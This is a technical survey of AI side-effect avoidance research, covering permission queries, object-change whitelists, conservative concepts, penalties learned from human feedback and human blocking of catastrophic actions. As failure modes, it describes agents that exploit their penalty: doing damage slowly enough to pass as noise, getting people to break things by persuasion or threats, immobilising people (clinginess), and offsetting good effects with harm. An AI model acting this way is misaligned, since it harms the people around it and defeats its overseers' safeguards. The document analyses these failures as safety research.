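$$h_{SC}(\phi) = p_F(\phi)\,\frac{|\mathcal{I}[\phi]|}{|\mathcal{I}|} + p_L(\phi)\,\frac{|\mathcal{D}[\phi]|}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

The score adds up the fraction of each list that the robot can expect to cross off. In the two-route example, the IISs are {1} and {2,3}. Feature 1 scores $0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75$, and features 2 and 3 each score $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$, so the heuristic correctly starts with feature 1.

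It works poorly when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Feature 1 still scores highest, 0.55 against 0.5, but a safe policy is unlikely to exist, and the quickest way to prove that none does is to get refusals for features 2 and 3. Starting with feature 1 takes 2.71 questions on average, compared with 2.09 for feature 2.

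The *inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic* takes the likely outcome into account by estimating how many questions remain:

$$ICR = \frac{P(\text{safe policy exists})\,|\mathcal{I}|}{\max_\phi p_F(\phi)\,|\mathcal{I}[\phi]|} + \frac{P(\text{none exists})\,|\mathcal{D}|}{\max_\phi p_L(\phi)\,|\mathcal{D}[\phi]|}$$

Each fraction is the expected number of sets the robot must cover, divided by the most it can expect to cover with one question. For each possible question, the robot averages the estimate over the two answers, and it asks the question with the lowest average. In the skewed example, the average is about 1.21 for feature 2 and 3.33 for feature 1, so the robot asks about feature 2 first.

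The estimate can be far too high because it adds two fractions. Each fraction is a lower bound on the number of remaining questions, but their sum can exceed that number. For example, if feature 1 turns out to be free, the robot needs 1.9 more questions on average, but the fractions are 1.9 and 1.8, so the estimate is 3.7.

### What adaptive submodularity guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that the number of sets crossed off each list is *adaptive submodular*. This property is a form of diminishing returns in which the expected gain from an item never increases as more information comes in. Golovin and Krause (2010) introduced it in *Adaptive Submodularity* and showed that it makes a greedy rule, which always takes the item with the largest expected gain, competitive with the best possible strategy.

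The guarantee for covering problems also requires that full coverage be achievable whatever the items turn out to be (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024, *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*). The robot can cross off all the IISs only if a safe policy exists, and all the routes only if none exists, and it does not know in advance which is the case.

Telling the robot the outcome would not fully fix this, because the features would no longer be independent. Suppose two routes each need a different feature to be free, each feature is free with probability 0.5, and the robot knows that at least one is free. The chance that feature 2 is free starts at 2/3 and rises to 1 if the user refuses feature 1. The refusal therefore increases the expected gain from asking about feature 2, which adaptive submodularity rules out.

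Zhang and colleagues left a performance bound for future work, but an older result supplies one for the set-cover heuristic. Deshpande, Hellerstein and Kletenik (2013), in *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover*, combine the two lists by multiplying the numbers of sets left on them. The product reaches zero as soon as either list is finished, so full coverage is always achievable. A question about $\phi$ reduces the product on average by

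$$p_F(\phi)\,|\mathcal{D}|\,|\mathcal{I}[\phi]| + p_L(\phi)\,|\mathcal{I}|\,|\mathcal{D}[\phi]| = |\mathcal{D}|\,|\mathcal{I}|\;h_{SC}(\phi)$$

The set-cover heuristic is therefore the greedy rule for this product, as long as the list of IISs is complete and the robot counts sets separately even if they become identical. The heuristic asks on average at most $1 + \ln(|\mathcal{D}|\,|\mathcal{I}|)$ times as many questions as the best strategy, where $|\mathcal{D}|$ and $|\mathcal{I}|$ are the initial sizes of the lists.

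Deshpande and colleagues took this factor from Golovin and Krause, whose original proof had a flaw. Golovin and Krause later replaced the factor with its square, but Harris and Nagarajan found a counterexample to that. They also report that other researchers have since proved the original factor for independent items, so it applies to the robot's features if those are independent. The bound is loose. In the two-route example it allows 2.39 times the optimal number of questions, while in the skewed case the heuristic needed 1.30 times as many.

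### How many questions the robot asked

Zhang and colleagues tested the heuristics on a 6 by 6 grid with five random walls and 10, 12 or 14 random carpets. They drew each carpet's probability of permission at random between 0 and 1, and ran 200 trials for each data point.

Both heuristics came close to the optimal number of questions and beat the simpler strategies. The inverse coverage ratio did slightly better than the set-cover score but took slightly more computing time. The exact method enumerates every way of marking the relevant features as free, locked or unknown, which is up to $3^n$ combinations for $n$ features. With 14 carpets it took about 41 seconds per query, a long wait for a user answering yes-or-no questions.

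A further experiment kept 14 carpets and varied how permissive the user was. A strategy that used only the list of IISs did well when most carpets were likely to be free, and one that used only the routes did well when most were likely to be locked. The two combined heuristics stayed near the optimum throughout. A strategy based on the probability that a safe policy exists had almost matched the set-cover heuristic in the first experiment, but it did much worse for some ranges of permissiveness.

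The largest test used a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets and 20 walls. The robot spent five seconds building partial lists of routes and IISs, and used the linear program to decide when to stop asking questions. The exact method was too slow to run, so the researchers compared the heuristics with an oracle that already knew the answers and asked only the questions needed to prove the outcome. The inverse coverage ratio came closest to the oracle. No real strategy could be expected to match the oracle, so the comparison doesn't show how far the heuristics were from the best achievable result.

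In the experiments, all the answers were simulated and the robot had the correct probabilities. A robot in a new house would have to estimate them, perhaps from other households, and the experiments do not test how many more questions it would need to ask if its estimates were poor. They also treat every question as equally easy to answer.

### When no safe plan exists

Once a robot has established that no safe policy exists, it tells the user it cannot reach the goal safely, and stops. Stopping is sensible if the locked features protect something important, but less so if the user would rather clean a carpet than leave the switch on. She may have refused to let the robot dirty the carpet because she assumed it would use the door, then refused the door because of the cat. The robot can't tell from her answers which change she would mind less, though a learned penalty could show this.

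The robot could at least make a better report by telling the user that it needs permission for either the carpet or the door, so that she can reconsider. It already has a list of routes and the refusals that block each one.

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how language-model agents handle risk, accepts a similar range of responses. When an agent must intervene to avoid a risk instead of fulfilling the request, it may refuse, warn the user, ask for clarification or authorisation, or propose an alternative. If the agent can fulfil the request safely, it should do so and not refuse just because there is a risk.

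### Later work on asking for help

Zhang and colleagues assume the user understands the features. In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) consider users who are wrong about how the robot's world works. In their example, a supervisor wants the robot to reach a safe end state by pressing one of two switches, but has mixed up the switches. Any reward function that looks right to her will send the robot to the unsafe state.

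Their method uses the reward function as evidence of which states the user expected the robot to reach or avoid, then asks questions to clarify these expectations. Like the 2020 method, it uses linear programs and aims to find an acceptable policy or recognise that it cannot. The researchers link unspecified side effects to the same kind of error, since people may not mention states they wrongly consider impossible, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

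Other researchers drop the list of features and let the agent ask a mentor what to do in its current state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, an agent either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that falls towards zero.

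*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) develops this approach. Its agent acts on its own in states close to those it has already asked about, and otherwise asks its mentor. One answer can therefore cover many similar situations, whereas the switch robot learns nothing about one carpet from an answer about another. The guarantee is weaker, though. The agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does, but it may act without explicit permission, which the switch robot never does as long as its model of the world is correct.

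## Whitelists of permitted changes

The switch robot's permissions apply to a single house, so each new house needs a new list of features. A *whitelist* of object changes refers to kinds of objects instead, so permission for raw eggs to become omelettes applies in every kitchen.

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a whitelist in *Worrying about the Vase* in June 2018. Amodei and colleagues had warned that it may not be feasible to list every disruption, so Turner had the designer list a few permitted changes instead. The agent incurs a penalty for all other changes.

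### From recognised objects to a penalty

The agent divides what it perceives into objects. For each object it keeps a probability for every class it knows, such as vase, jug or shards, and it updates these probabilities as it acts. It treats a shift in probability from one class to another as a change in the object. To build the whitelist, the designer shows the agent examples of acceptable behaviour, for instance on video, and the agent records the changes it sees. The agent then subtracts a penalty from its task reward for any unlisted change, in proportion to the probability that moved.

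Turner's post describes the penalty in words. For a single object, one way to write it is

$$\text{Penalty}_W = \lambda \sum_{(a,b)\,\notin\, W} \frac{\ell_a\, g_b}{m}$$

Here $W$ is the whitelist, $\ell_a$ is how much probability class $a$ loses, $g_b$ is how much probability class $b$ gains, and $m$ is the total probability moved. The fraction divides each loss among the gaining classes. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against the task reward.

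Suppose a robot assigns an ornament a 0.80 probability of being a vase, 0.15 of being a jug and 0.05 of being shards. The robot bumps into it, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90. The shards class has gained 0.75 from the vase class and 0.10 from the jug class. If neither change is on the whitelist, the penalty is $0.85\lambda$, which the robot can calculate without deciding whether the ornament was a vase or a jug.

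Uncertainty causes more trouble when no object has changed. If the robot moves closer and gets a better view, the probability of "vase" might rise from 0.6 to 0.9 while that of "jug" falls, and the formula would count this as a jug turning into a vase. Turner therefore reduces the penalty according to the probability that noise caused the shift. He points out that an agent could exploit this by doing damage so slowly that each step looks like noise. A reader of the post worried that an agent penalised for changes in its beliefs has a reason to learn as little as possible.

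### Why a few examples go a long way

With 20 object classes, there are $20 \times 19 = 380$ possible changes from one class to another. The order matters because turning a vase into shards is different from turning shards into a vase. If the examples contain 12 benign changes, the agent is penalised for the other 368, so it will avoid breaking a vase even if it has never seen one broken. A list of 12 harmful changes would leave 368 unpenalised, including any harmful ones the designer forgot to include.

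Each further example can only make the agent more permissive. Turner says an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities but not to unsafe behaviour. However, many of the 368 unlisted changes may be harmless too. If people would accept 100 of the 380 changes, the agent can make only 12 of those without penalty. A kitchen robot that has watched people make omelettes is still penalised for baking a cake.

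The examples must also contain no unwanted changes. If someone drops a glass in one of the videos, the agent adds breaking glasses to its list. Even a correct example can permit too much, because the list records only classes. A video of someone shredding junk mail would allow the agent to shred any paper it finds, including a birth certificate.

The agent can also combine listed changes. If it may turn $a$ into $b$ and $b$ into $c$, it can get from $a$ to $c$ without a penalty. Another reader noted that the direct change from $a$ to $c$ might still be penalised, and suggested adding all such direct changes to the list. In the example with 20 classes, a list of 12 changes that form a single chain through 13 classes would grow to 78 permitted changes and leave 302 penalised. But people may accept each change only in its usual setting. For example, they cook vegetables into soup and throw away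 old soup, and a robot that combined the two could throw away fresh vegetables.

### Allowing similar changes

An agent with an exact list would incur a penalty for peeling a potato even if it had seen someone peel a carrot. Turner sketched a version that takes similarity into account. It uses a *latent space*, in which a trained model represents each object as a point and similar objects should lie close together. A change moves an object from a point $z_1$ to a point $z_2$. Its dissimilarity to the permitted changes is

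$$D(z_1,z_2) = \min_{(z_s,z_e)\in W} \big[\, d(z_1,z_s) + d(z_2,z_e) \,\big]$$

where $z_s$ and $z_e$ are the start and end of a listed change and $d$ is ordinary distance. Suppose peeling a carrot is on the list. A whole potato lies at a distance of 1 from a whole carrot, and a peeled potato at 1 from a peeled carrot, so peeling the potato scores 2. If a vase lies 9 from the whole carrot and shards lie 8 from the peeled one, smashing the vase scores 17.

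Taken literally, the formula measures how far a change is from a listed one and ignores how large the change is, so it can penalize a small change more than a large one. If a scratched vase is at distance 9 from the peeled carrot, scratching the vase scores 18, which is more than smashing it. The designer could correct this by treating "stays as it is" as a listed change for every object. The score could then never exceed the distance between $z_1$ and $z_2$, so a small scratch would get a small penalty.

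Deciding which similarities should count is harder. For a robot that may paint tiles any of four colours, an exact list needs 12 entries, and a few examples are unlikely to show them all. The agent could generalise from painting a red tile blue to painting a blue tile red. But a reader asked how an agent that reasons this way could run a traffic light, where permission to switch from red to green does not imply permission to switch back. Turner replied that the agent might have to do without the unlisted paint jobs. He added that in a latent space, listing one paint job would reduce the penalty for the others but not remove it.

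### The gridworld test

Turner compared two agents in 100 randomly generated gridworlds, each a grid of at most 5 by 5 squares. Both agents used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Both received a reward for reaching a goal square quickly and no explicit penalty for breaking things, but only one had a whitelist. Turner simulated the object classifier, giving it an average confidence of 0.8 in each object's true class and adding varying amounts of noise.

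The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. With moderate noise, the whitelist agent completed every level without a side effect. As the noise grew, it began to fail some levels, up to 10 of the 100, so it erred mostly on the side of caution.

The test shows that the penalty works when an agent can recognise the objects and the harm is a simple change of object class. A real robot would also have to track objects. Turner notes that it must distinguish a vase that has left the camera's view from one that has ceased to exist. Otherwise, the robot could start a process that causes damage, look away, and treat the wreckage as a new object when it looked back.

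### Harm that leaves the class unchanged

Breaking a vase changes the kind of object it is, but many side effects people care about leave an object's class the same. On its way to the switch, the robot might dirty a carpet, push a box aside and leave a door open. If the classes are as coarse as "carpet", "box" and "door", the robot would incur no penalty for any of this.

The designer can split a class by state, for example into clean and dirty carpets or open and closed doors. Splitting each of 20 classes in two gives 40 classes and 1,560 possible changes, so the same 12 examples cover a much smaller share. Splitting also doesn't handle some changes, such as one reader's example of a robot moving a book out of its owner's reach. Turner admitted that he had not thought about how hard it can be for people to retrieve misplaced objects, and he was unsure whether a whitelist should penalise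 movement at all.

His own example is a strong magnet passed over a hard drive, which destroys the data but leaves an object that is still a hard drive. Side effects on what people know are even less like a change of class. *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (Klassen et al., 2022) studies unintended changes to the knowledge or beliefs of others. A robot that puts car keys away in a drawer changes neither the keys nor the drawer, but the owner now has a false belief about where the keys are.

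The agent's classes may also change as it learns. Turner imagines an agent that is penalized for breaking a floor up into tiles. If it later sees the floor as a collection of tiles, it can remove them without any change of class.

People also disagree about which changes are acceptable. A reader of the post observed that people will probably never agree on whether graffiti is art or vandalism. A list learned from examples reflects the views of whoever chose the examples. Housemates could allow only the changes on everybody's list, which would be safe but would make an already restrictive agent more restrictive.

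### Clinginess

In Turner's basic version, the agent incurs a penalty for every unlisted change it observes, whoever caused it. Suppose breaking eggs is not on the list and the robot's owner starts to make breakfast. The robot can avoid a penalty by taking the eggs away. Turner calls an agent *clingy* if it restrains other people's effects as well as its own. In the extreme case, it might seal everything in the house into some protected state and then do its task. One critic called clinginess the most damning failure of the approach, since a safeguard should not make a well-behaved agent worse.

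Some other penalties have the same fault. In *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, Krakovna and colleagues (2018) note that these penalties give an agent an incentive to prevent any irreversible change, including changes made by other agents. In a comment on Turner's post, Krakovna suggested comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The agent would then be penalized only for unlisted changes that inaction would not have produced. The owner would have broken the eggs even if the robot had done nothing, so the robot would have no reason to interfere.

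Turner replied that people also react to what an agent does. If the robot brings in the shopping and the owner decides to bake, she will break eggs that would not have been broken without the robot, so the robot would still have a reason to keep her away from the eggs.

He took up this problem two weeks later in *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*. In one of his examples, a machine pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it. A comparison with inaction attributes the breakage to the machine, because the person could not have broken the vase there if the machine had not moved it.

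Turner's solution assigns responsibility one step at a time. At each step the agent runs two simulations, one in which it takes its next action and one in which it stops. It is responsible for effects that appear only when it acts, as long as they also occur in the actual outcome. Let $E(\pi_H,\pi_M)$ be the set of effects when the person follows the policy $\pi_H$ and the machine follows $\pi_M$, and let $\pi^{:t}$ be a policy that stops after $t$ steps. One way to write the rule, leaving out the person's later reactions, is

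$$E(\pi_H,\pi_M)\ \cap\ \bigcup_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,E(\pi_H^{:t-1},\pi_M^{:t}) \setminus E(\pi_H^{:t-1},\pi_M^{:t-1})\,\Big]$$

When the machine pushes the vase, both simulations leave out what the person does next, so the breakage does not count against the machine. Taking the intersection with the actual outcome handles the case where the machine pushes a vase off a table and then catches it. The vase would break if the machine stopped after the push, but it does not break under the full plan, so the machine gets no penalty.

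Krakovna objected that the rule might miss delayed harm. An agent could put a vase on a conveyor belt that breaks it several steps later, by which time both simulations would include the breakage. Turner answered that each simulation extends into the future, so the breakage appears as soon as the agent puts the vase on the belt, and it counts only once. But this requires the agent to predict the distant results of each action. Turner assumed a perfect model of the world and of other people, and he agreed that this was a strong assumption.

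Even with a perfect model, the agent can avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage, because the rule does not hold it responsible for their choices. A robot penalised for breaking a vase could persuade or threaten someone else into breaking it. Turner regarded this weakness as possibly fundamental. Holding the agent responsible for people's reactions would instead give it an incentive to restrict those reactions. Turner came to suspect that no concise rule could avoid judgments about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Krakovna was less sure that penalising reactions would create an incentive to restrict them. Immobilising people is itself a large effect, so the penalty might teach an agent not to influence people unduly.

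### Whether an agent would offset its good effects

Some penalties encourage *offsetting*, in which an agent cancels a good effect with a bad one. Turner's example is an agent that cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low. He claimed that whitelisting avoids this. In the simplest cases it does, because the agent incurs no penalty for saving a vase, only for breaking it afterwards.

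Krakovna objected that a cure for cancer has many consequences, such as longer lives, and that the agent could have an incentive to undo any that are missing from the whitelist. Turner attributed this problem to clinginess. People who survive go on to break things, and an agent that is penalised for what they break might cure them and then immobilise them.

One of Turner's suggestions for reducing clinginess could bring offsetting back. It would give the agent a quota for each type of change, equal to the number that would have occurred without the agent. If one vase was about to fall, a robot that caught it could then break a different vase without penalty. The step-by-step rule prevents this because it matches particular effects at particular times.

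### Compared with permission over features

In the comments, Krakovna pointed out that the method was similar to the work of Zhang and colleagues. Turner listed what he saw as its advantages: the designer does not have to list every feature of the environment, the agent does not need a complete model of it, and the penalty fits into many kinds of reinforcement learning because it only alters the reward. He also doubted that anyone could define features cleanly outside toy problems, asking whether a door that is unlocked, or slightly ajar, counts as open.

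The question about the door applies equally to his classes. But his method saves work, because a classifier trained once can be used in many houses.

More importantly, Turner's agent can trade a side effect for reward, whereas the switch robot never makes a change that nobody has permitted. This lets Turner's agent act when every option has some unlisted effect, but it also makes the agent's safety depend on $\lambda$. If breaking the ornament in the earlier example saved the robot time worth 10, the robot would break it whenever $\lambda$ was below about 11.8.

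Both methods can include questions. Krakovna worried that a whitelist would prevent an agent from finding useful but unforeseen solutions, though she thought it would help if the agent could ask about unlisted effects. Turner suggested that an agent could look for an unlisted change that blocks many rewarding plans and ask to add it. One answer would cover every object of that class, so it would save more questions than an answer about a single box, but a mistaken "yes" would do more damage. He also wanted the agent to be indifferent to the answer so that it would have no reason to manipulate the person giving it. If the agent could ask questions, he worried less about missed solutions than about a capable agent finding harmful plans made up of permitted changes.

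### Staying close to known good examples

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a related idea, the *conservative concept*, which is a rule that stays fairly simple while accepting as little as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains it with a number puzzle. Someone has a rule in mind that accepts 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but it also accepts −1 and enormous numbers unlike any of the examples. "Primes between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and accepts far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts the fewest, but it just lists the examples, so a system using it could never recognise a new case.

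Turner's exact whitelist resembles the bare list at the level of classes. Yudkowsky wanted a system to generalise a little further. After seeing five burritos and five other things, it should be able to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. If it learns only the simplest rule that separates the examples, that rule need not exclude poison. Adding a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might not teach it to avoid ricin. A conservative rule would keep the new burrito close to the five good ones, none of which contains any poison.

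Training a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives, as commenters on the page suggested, would not be enough to get this effect. The rule "all odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the seven examples, so the penalty would never apply, and a preference for simplicity would still select that rule. Yudkowsky replied that examples may be ambiguous in ways their author has not noticed.

Christiano (2016) questioned whether conservative concepts need separate work. He argued that if "burrito" means whatever some identification process would accept, a system that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can already use it to earn a high reward. If the system has to generalise the concept to new data as people intend, he saw little hope of success.

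Yudkowsky applied the same idea to plans. A conservative planner would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, as people usually do, rather than by building it with nanomachines. If an unusual step seemed much better, the system could ask the user before taking it. This resembles asking to extend a whitelist, but it covers the method as well as the resulting change. Yudkowsky warned that a powerful optimiser would search for dangerous cases that still counted as conservative, so the definition of "conservative" would have to be free of loopholes.

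### Later work without a list

Turner tested whitelisting in small gridworlds with simulated recognition and soon moved on to *attainable utility preservation*, which needs no list. This method penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports tests on four tasks in SafeLife, a suite of more complex and chaotic simulated worlds. A single randomly generated goal was enough to discourage side effects in these tasks, although the earlier gridworld experiments had used many. Because the method uses no examples from people, it cannot learn that a particular resident is happy for the robot to break eggs.

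*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes an algorithm that learns from how people have left a room. In one toy example, a vase stands far from the person's path but directly on the robot's. The algorithm cannot learn that the vase matters, because the person would not have knocked it over even if they didn't care about it. A whitelist agent would avoid the vase by default, provided it recognised the vase and had seen no example of one being broken.

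## Learning a penalty from approvals, corrections and demonstrations

A robot choosing between dirtying a rug and taking a longer route needs to know how bad the dirt is, which a list of permitted changes doesn't specify. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein proposed a way for an agent to learn this from feedback, and they expanded the work in their 2022 paper.

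The agent collects feedback on its actions, fits a model that predicts the penalty for actions nobody has commented on, and plans again using the predictions. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For the box-pushing robot, it uses two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what surface is under it, so a complaint about one patch of rug applies to every other patch of the same type.

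### Putting the task first

The agent now has two scores for each plan, one for the task and one for side effects. It ranks plans *lexicographically*, with the task score first. Under a strict ranking, side effects would matter only between plans with equal task scores, so the robot would avoid the rug only if another route were exactly as fast. The *slack* relaxes this by setting how much task performance the agent may give up to reduce side effects. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) developed the planning model for semi-autonomous cars in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*.

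Suppose the route over the rug takes 20 steps and the route around it takes 23. The robot crosses the rug with a slack of 2 but goes around it with a slack of 3. Increasing the slack to 10 doesn't change the route, because the robot picks the fastest of the plans that cause the least harm.

Let $Q_1(s,a)$ be the expected total task reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does as well as it can at the task. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions in

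$$A_2(s) = \{\,a \in A : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - Q_1(s,a) \le \eta\,\}, \qquad \eta = (1-\gamma)\,\delta$$

and chooses among them to minimise the expected total penalty. Here $\delta$ is the slack for the whole task, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\eta$ is the loss the agent may accept in any one state. If the agent lost $\eta$ at every step, its discounted losses would add up to $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \eta/(1-\gamma) = \delta$. Wray and colleagues use this sum to prove that the total loss never exceeds the slack.

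The user can choose the slack, or an algorithm can calculate the smallest slack that avoids side effects altogether. The algorithm finds the best plan for the task alone, then removes every action that has a negative side effect and finds the best remaining plan. The slack is the difference in value between the two plans, which is 3 in the example. If no plan remains, the side effects are unavoidable, so the algorithm returns infinity and the user has to choose the slack.

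If the agent has wrongly learned that a harmless action has a side effect, the algorithm removes that action too and may compute a larger slack than the task needs. The algorithm also aims only to avoid side effects completely. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a case where avoiding all side effects requires a slack of 50% of the task's best value, while a slack of 25% leaves a penalty of only 3. Many users would prefer the smaller slack. The researchers suggest showing people several plans with different slacks, since choosing a number in the abstract requires a good understanding of the trade-off.

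Putting the task first makes sense only if the side effects are fairly mild. The researchers say the order may have to change for safety-critical ones. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a theoretical study of lexicographic objectives, these objectives suit only goals that people would not trade against each other, and such goals may be uncommon in practice. Slack makes the ranking less rigid, but the user still cannot express a rate of exchange, such as one extra step per dirty patch.

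The original model of Wray and colleagues also lets the order of objectives vary with the state. When the driver is tired, for example, the car gives priority to roads where it can drive itself and allows no slack. A household robot could put avoiding side effects first near a vase and the task first elsewhere, although Saisubramanian and colleagues use the same order in every state.

### Turning feedback into penalties

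In the most informative kind of feedback, the agent picks a state and an action at random, and a person gives the exact penalty. With enough answers, the agent learns the true penalty function, but the researchers concede that expecting such precise answers is often unrealistic. The other kinds of human feedback only separate acceptable from unacceptable actions. The agent gives acceptable actions a penalty of 0 and all unacceptable actions the same penalty, $k$. In the experiments, $k$ was the largest penalty in the problem.

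For *approval*, the agent again picks states and actions at random, and the person accepts or rejects each one. A strict judge rejects every action with a negative side effect, so the agent learns to treat mild harm as severe. A lenient judge rejects only actions that cause severe harm, so the agent learns nothing about mild harm. Either judge may find it hard to assess an isolated action without seeing what the agent is trying to do.

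For *corrections*, the agent carries out its usual plan while a person watches. If the agent is about to do something unacceptable, the person stops it and names an acceptable action, or the least harmful one if every action does some harm. The agent gives a penalty of 0 to the correction and to any action the person allowed. It gives a penalty of $k$ to every other action in the state where the person stopped it.

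This rule labels some harmless actions as bad. For example, a simulated car can move in four directions at two speeds, giving it eight actions. It is about to drive fast through a puddle, and the person tells it to go straight on slowly. The car marks the other seven actions as bad. Four of them are fast and would splash, but the other three are slow turns that would not. The car still has one safe action to choose, but if that action would exceed the slack, the car can't distinguish the harmless turns from the actions that splash.

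The agent could instead label only the action that the person stopped. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) does this, treating corrections as direct evidence about the agent's own choice. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes RLIF, a method that gives the agent a negative reward when a person steps in and does not assume that the person's correction was nearly optimal. Such labels are more accurate, but the agent learns less from each intervention, so it may try another bad action next time and need a second correction.

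For *demonstrations*, a person does the whole task while the agent compares each of the person's actions with the one it would have taken. The agent gives its own action a penalty of $k$ where the two differ and 0 where they agree. It uses the comparison only to find side effects, not to copy the person.

A difference between the person's action and the robot's is weak evidence that the robot's would be harmful. The person may walk to the left of a table where the robot would have gone right, and neither route may bother anyone. Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that an agent that ignores this possibility will mark many safe states as dangerous. One of their remedies is for the agent to ask, after the demonstration, whether each of its differing actions would have been acceptable. Another is to combine repeated labels for the same state and estimate statistically how often the labels are wrong.

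Demonstrations also provide no labels for states the demonstrator never visits. If someone always walks around the rug, the agent has to guess what happens on it. Corrections fill this gap better because they cover the route the agent itself would take.

Finally, the agent can learn without human feedback by trying actions and receiving the penalties directly. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this in a simulator, with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a random action at each step. Somebody still has to program the simulator with the right penalties. Each form of feedback has weaknesses, and in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) the agent chooses among several forms as it learns.

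### Box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on box-pushing and driving tasks in 15 by 15 grids. They used five layouts for each task and averaged the results over 100 trials. In the box-pushing task, one type of surface carried the severe penalty of 10, another carried the mild penalty of 5, and the rest had no penalty. In the driving task, crossing a cell cost 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a puddle incurred the mild penalty, or the severe one if pedestrians were nearby. The agent could ask up to 7,000 queries.

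When the side effects were avoidable, corrections needed the fewest samples. Strict approval and random queries with exact penalties both greatly reduced the penalty by 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the agent learned nothing about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but the penalty could stay high however many the agent saw. The demonstrations gave the agent too few examples of harmful actions, and the demonstrated route sometimes took longer than the slack allowed.

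Exploration also worked after a reasonable number of episodes, and how much the agent explored made little difference. All three versions stayed mostly near the agent's usual route. Random queries covered far more of the grid, but the agent rarely needed information about distant cells.

The researchers also tried a weighted sum instead of the lexicographic ranking, using a modified version of Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability method. With penalties learned from random queries, this method did poorly no matter how many queries were allowed. With perfect knowledge of the side effects, it sometimes did as well as an agent that knew them from the start, so errors in the learned penalties seem to have been the main problem.

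These tasks were easy to learn because they had so few features. Box-pushing had only six combinations of features (pushing or not, on three kinds of surface), and driving had eight. With 500 random queries, the agent gets dozens of answers per combination on average. A robot in a real house would face far more combinations, and even in these grids the method performed poorly when the researchers left out the features that mattered.

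To test the effect of slack, the researchers gave the agent 40% to 100% of the amount their algorithm had calculated. As the slack grew, the penalty tended to fall, while the task's cost rose only a little. The calculated slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost, so avoiding side effects in these layouts added little to that cost.

They also built box-pushing layouts in which every route to the goal crossed a damaging surface, and set the slack at 15%. Strict approval now did worse, because the agent could not tell mild harm from severe harm. The table shows how this can happen, using the experiment's penalties and two invented routes.

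| Feedback | Learned penalty for 3 severe cells | Learned penalty for 4 mild cells | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties | 30 | 20 | Mild |
| Strict approval | 30 | 40 | Severe |
| Lenient approval | 30 | 0 | Mild |

The strict judge's answers are all correct, but the agent takes the more harmful route. Demonstrations had done badly before but matched the other methods in these layouts.

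When rug covers the whole floor, better feedback cannot help much. The 2022 paper therefore also considers changing the environment, for example by moving the rug or laying a protective sheet over it. In the box-pushing tests, a simulated helper who had seen at most five of the agent's runs could choose a change that avoided the side effects without altering the agent's route. This requires a user who controls the room and is willing to rearrange it.

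A simulated oracle supplied all the feedback in these experiments. Its answers were always correct, with no lapses from fatigue or inattention. The researchers acknowledge that people are slow and make mistakes, and they leave the effect of such errors to future work.

### A person who blocks harmful actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, measured how much human time such oversight takes. Their agents learned three Atari games by trial and error while a person watched every frame and blocked any action that would lead to a catastrophe. Two of the researchers did the watching. The researchers chose which outcomes counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

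Whenever the person blocked an action, the game carried out a safe one instead and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the *Blocker*, to predict which actions the person would block. They set it to block an action even when it predicted only a small chance that the person would, since missing a catastrophe was worse than blocking a harmless move. The person stopped after about four and a half hours, and the Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

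In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight had no catastrophes and still played well, while agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers used it with other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were not blocked after the initial period of human oversight. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain by entering the zone, but the agent kept forgetting what it had learned and had to make the mistake again. Attempted catastrophes fell to zero when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice, but switching off only random choice did not help. An agent that plans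 with a fixed penalty function, like the box-pushing robot, avoids this forgetting because further practice at the task does not change the penalties.

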